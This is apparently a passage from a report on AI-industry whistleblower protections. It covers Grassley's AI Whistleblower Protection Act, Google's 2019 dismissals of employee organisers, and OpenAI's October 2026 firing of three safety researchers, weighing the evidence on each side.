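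Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. An employee who suffered retaliation could be reinstated and receive double back pay. To win, the employee would need to show only that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. Employees could not sign these rights away in a contract.

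The bill's supporters also see serious gaps in it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to a clause requiring that the employer failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. A company could point to almost any response and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill does not explicitly cover lost equity, which may be worth more than a researcher's salary, or retaliation through a foreign employee's visa. It also leaves out staff at independent organisations that test AI models, though they may be the first to notice that a company has misreported the results. Gitau and colleagues campaign for stronger whistleblower law, but readers can check these objections against the bill's text.

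The bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the public, which is its most important gap for press exposure. It would not have protected the people who gave Vox hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents, or a Google employee who leaked the Maven emails. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to public disclosures when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The law would still generally not cover petitions against a contract, because the signatories object to what the company sells and aren't reporting a hidden danger.

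The bill has broad support but has not yet become law. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That amendment was still pending in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, so even popular measures may have to wait.

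### What happened to Google's organisers

Google's staff had no such law to rely on in 2019, when several prominent organisers lost their jobs or left. Meredith Whittaker had helped lead the protest against Maven and the walkout over sexual harassment. In April she told colleagues that managers would let her stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at a research institute she had co-founded. Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, said managers had told her she would be demoted and had backed down only after she hired a lawyer. Google denied retaliating against either of them. Both had left by the end of July.

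In November Google dismissed four engineers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. It accused them of repeatedly breaking its data security rules by looking up and sharing information they did not need for their jobs. The engineers said Google was punishing them for organising. Rivers, Duke and Waldman had opposed possible work for the US border agency. The next month Google dismissed Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notification reminding colleagues of their right to organise. The notification appeared when they visited the website of a consultancy Google had hired, which was known for opposing unions.

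The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together over working conditions, investigated for about a year. In December 2020 one of its regional offices accused Google of illegally dismissing Berland and Spiers, questioning staff about their organising, and monitoring people who had looked at union material. The office did not at first pursue the other three dismissals, but the agency's acting general counsel took them up in 2021.

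The complaint against Google resembles a criminal charge more than a verdict, and the board does not seem to have issued a final ruling on the dismissals. It therefore goes too far to say, as people sometimes do, that the board found Google had broken the law. But the agency's staff had examined the evidence and did not accept Google's explanation, so the engineers' account has more support than their word alone.

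The case of Rivers, Duke and Waldman also shows how weakly labour law covers protests about AI. American law clearly protects employees who campaign together about pay or harassment. The protection is less clear when they object to a customer, and they would have to show that the dispute also concerned their own working conditions. The same problem would arise for most of the protests against Maven, Dragonfly and the Pentagon contracts of 2026.

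Google is not known to have dismissed anyone simply for signing the Maven letter. But a year and a half later, employees could see that organising could get them fired, and the later dismissals over Nimbus, like those at Microsoft, made that risk clearer. The dismissals and the closed mailing lists made it harder to repeat what the Maven protesters had done. We can't tell how many people kept quiet as a result, because employees who decide not to organise seldom say so.

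The consequences for individuals varied a great deal. Whittaker later became president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, and Kokotajlo kept his claim to his equity after OpenAI's promise. But both were unusually well known. The Intercept counted six people who left Google between December 2018 and March 2019 at least partly over Dragonfly. Most of them never became public figures. Someone with a family to support, or a visa that depends on the job, risks much more than a famous researcher.

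### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that the dismissals, and what people were saying about them, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

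OpenAI answered the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI said in the same statement, also quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which policies the researchers had broken or how.

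Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him, though not in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR.

Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to Korbak and colleagues, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it within minutes.

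Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. He says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and believed senior people at OpenAI supported the work. All three deny giving *The Information* the material for a 1 September article about OpenAI's models that are harder to monitor. They point out that the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

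Even if much of this is true, it doesn't settle whether OpenAI punished them for their views. Someone can have good reasons to talk to an outside auditor and still pass on something the rules forbid. The main disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers say the company was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not connect it with METR or the investigation, which leaves Korbak's account of what he was told unanswered.

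Some facts support the researchers' suspicion. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees at about the same time, for what seem to be different offences, and at least two of them worked closely with outsiders. Wang said they were not the first to leave in suspicious circumstances. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that he was dismissed partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. In January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal.

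Other facts favour OpenAI. An article based on leaked technical information gives any company an ordinary reason to investigate, and an investigation into one leak may turn up other breaches. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition about pacing AI development that summer, and there is no report that the company dismissed any of them for signing, so speaking about safety was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. But the petition demanded nothing of OpenAI, so signing it was a much milder act than working with outsiders who could criticise the company.

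The public statements are weak evidence of whether the dismissals were retaliation. A company would probably accuse employees of mishandling information whether it had caught them doing so or just wanted to get rid of critics. Employees might also call a fair dismissal retaliation, especially if they thought they had followed the rules. The best evidence would be the text and date of the policies, the findings of the investigation, and how the company treated other employees who had done the same things.

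The researchers' claim of a chilling effect does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Even if all three dismissals were justified, staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may avoid outside contacts altogether. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from people who had already left, but anyone who was afraid would have good reason not to say so publicly.

Grassley's bill would probably not have helped Korbak, because METR is neither a regulator nor part of his company. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with them. If OpenAI had such rules before October, publishing them would be the simplest way to support its claim that the three broke them.
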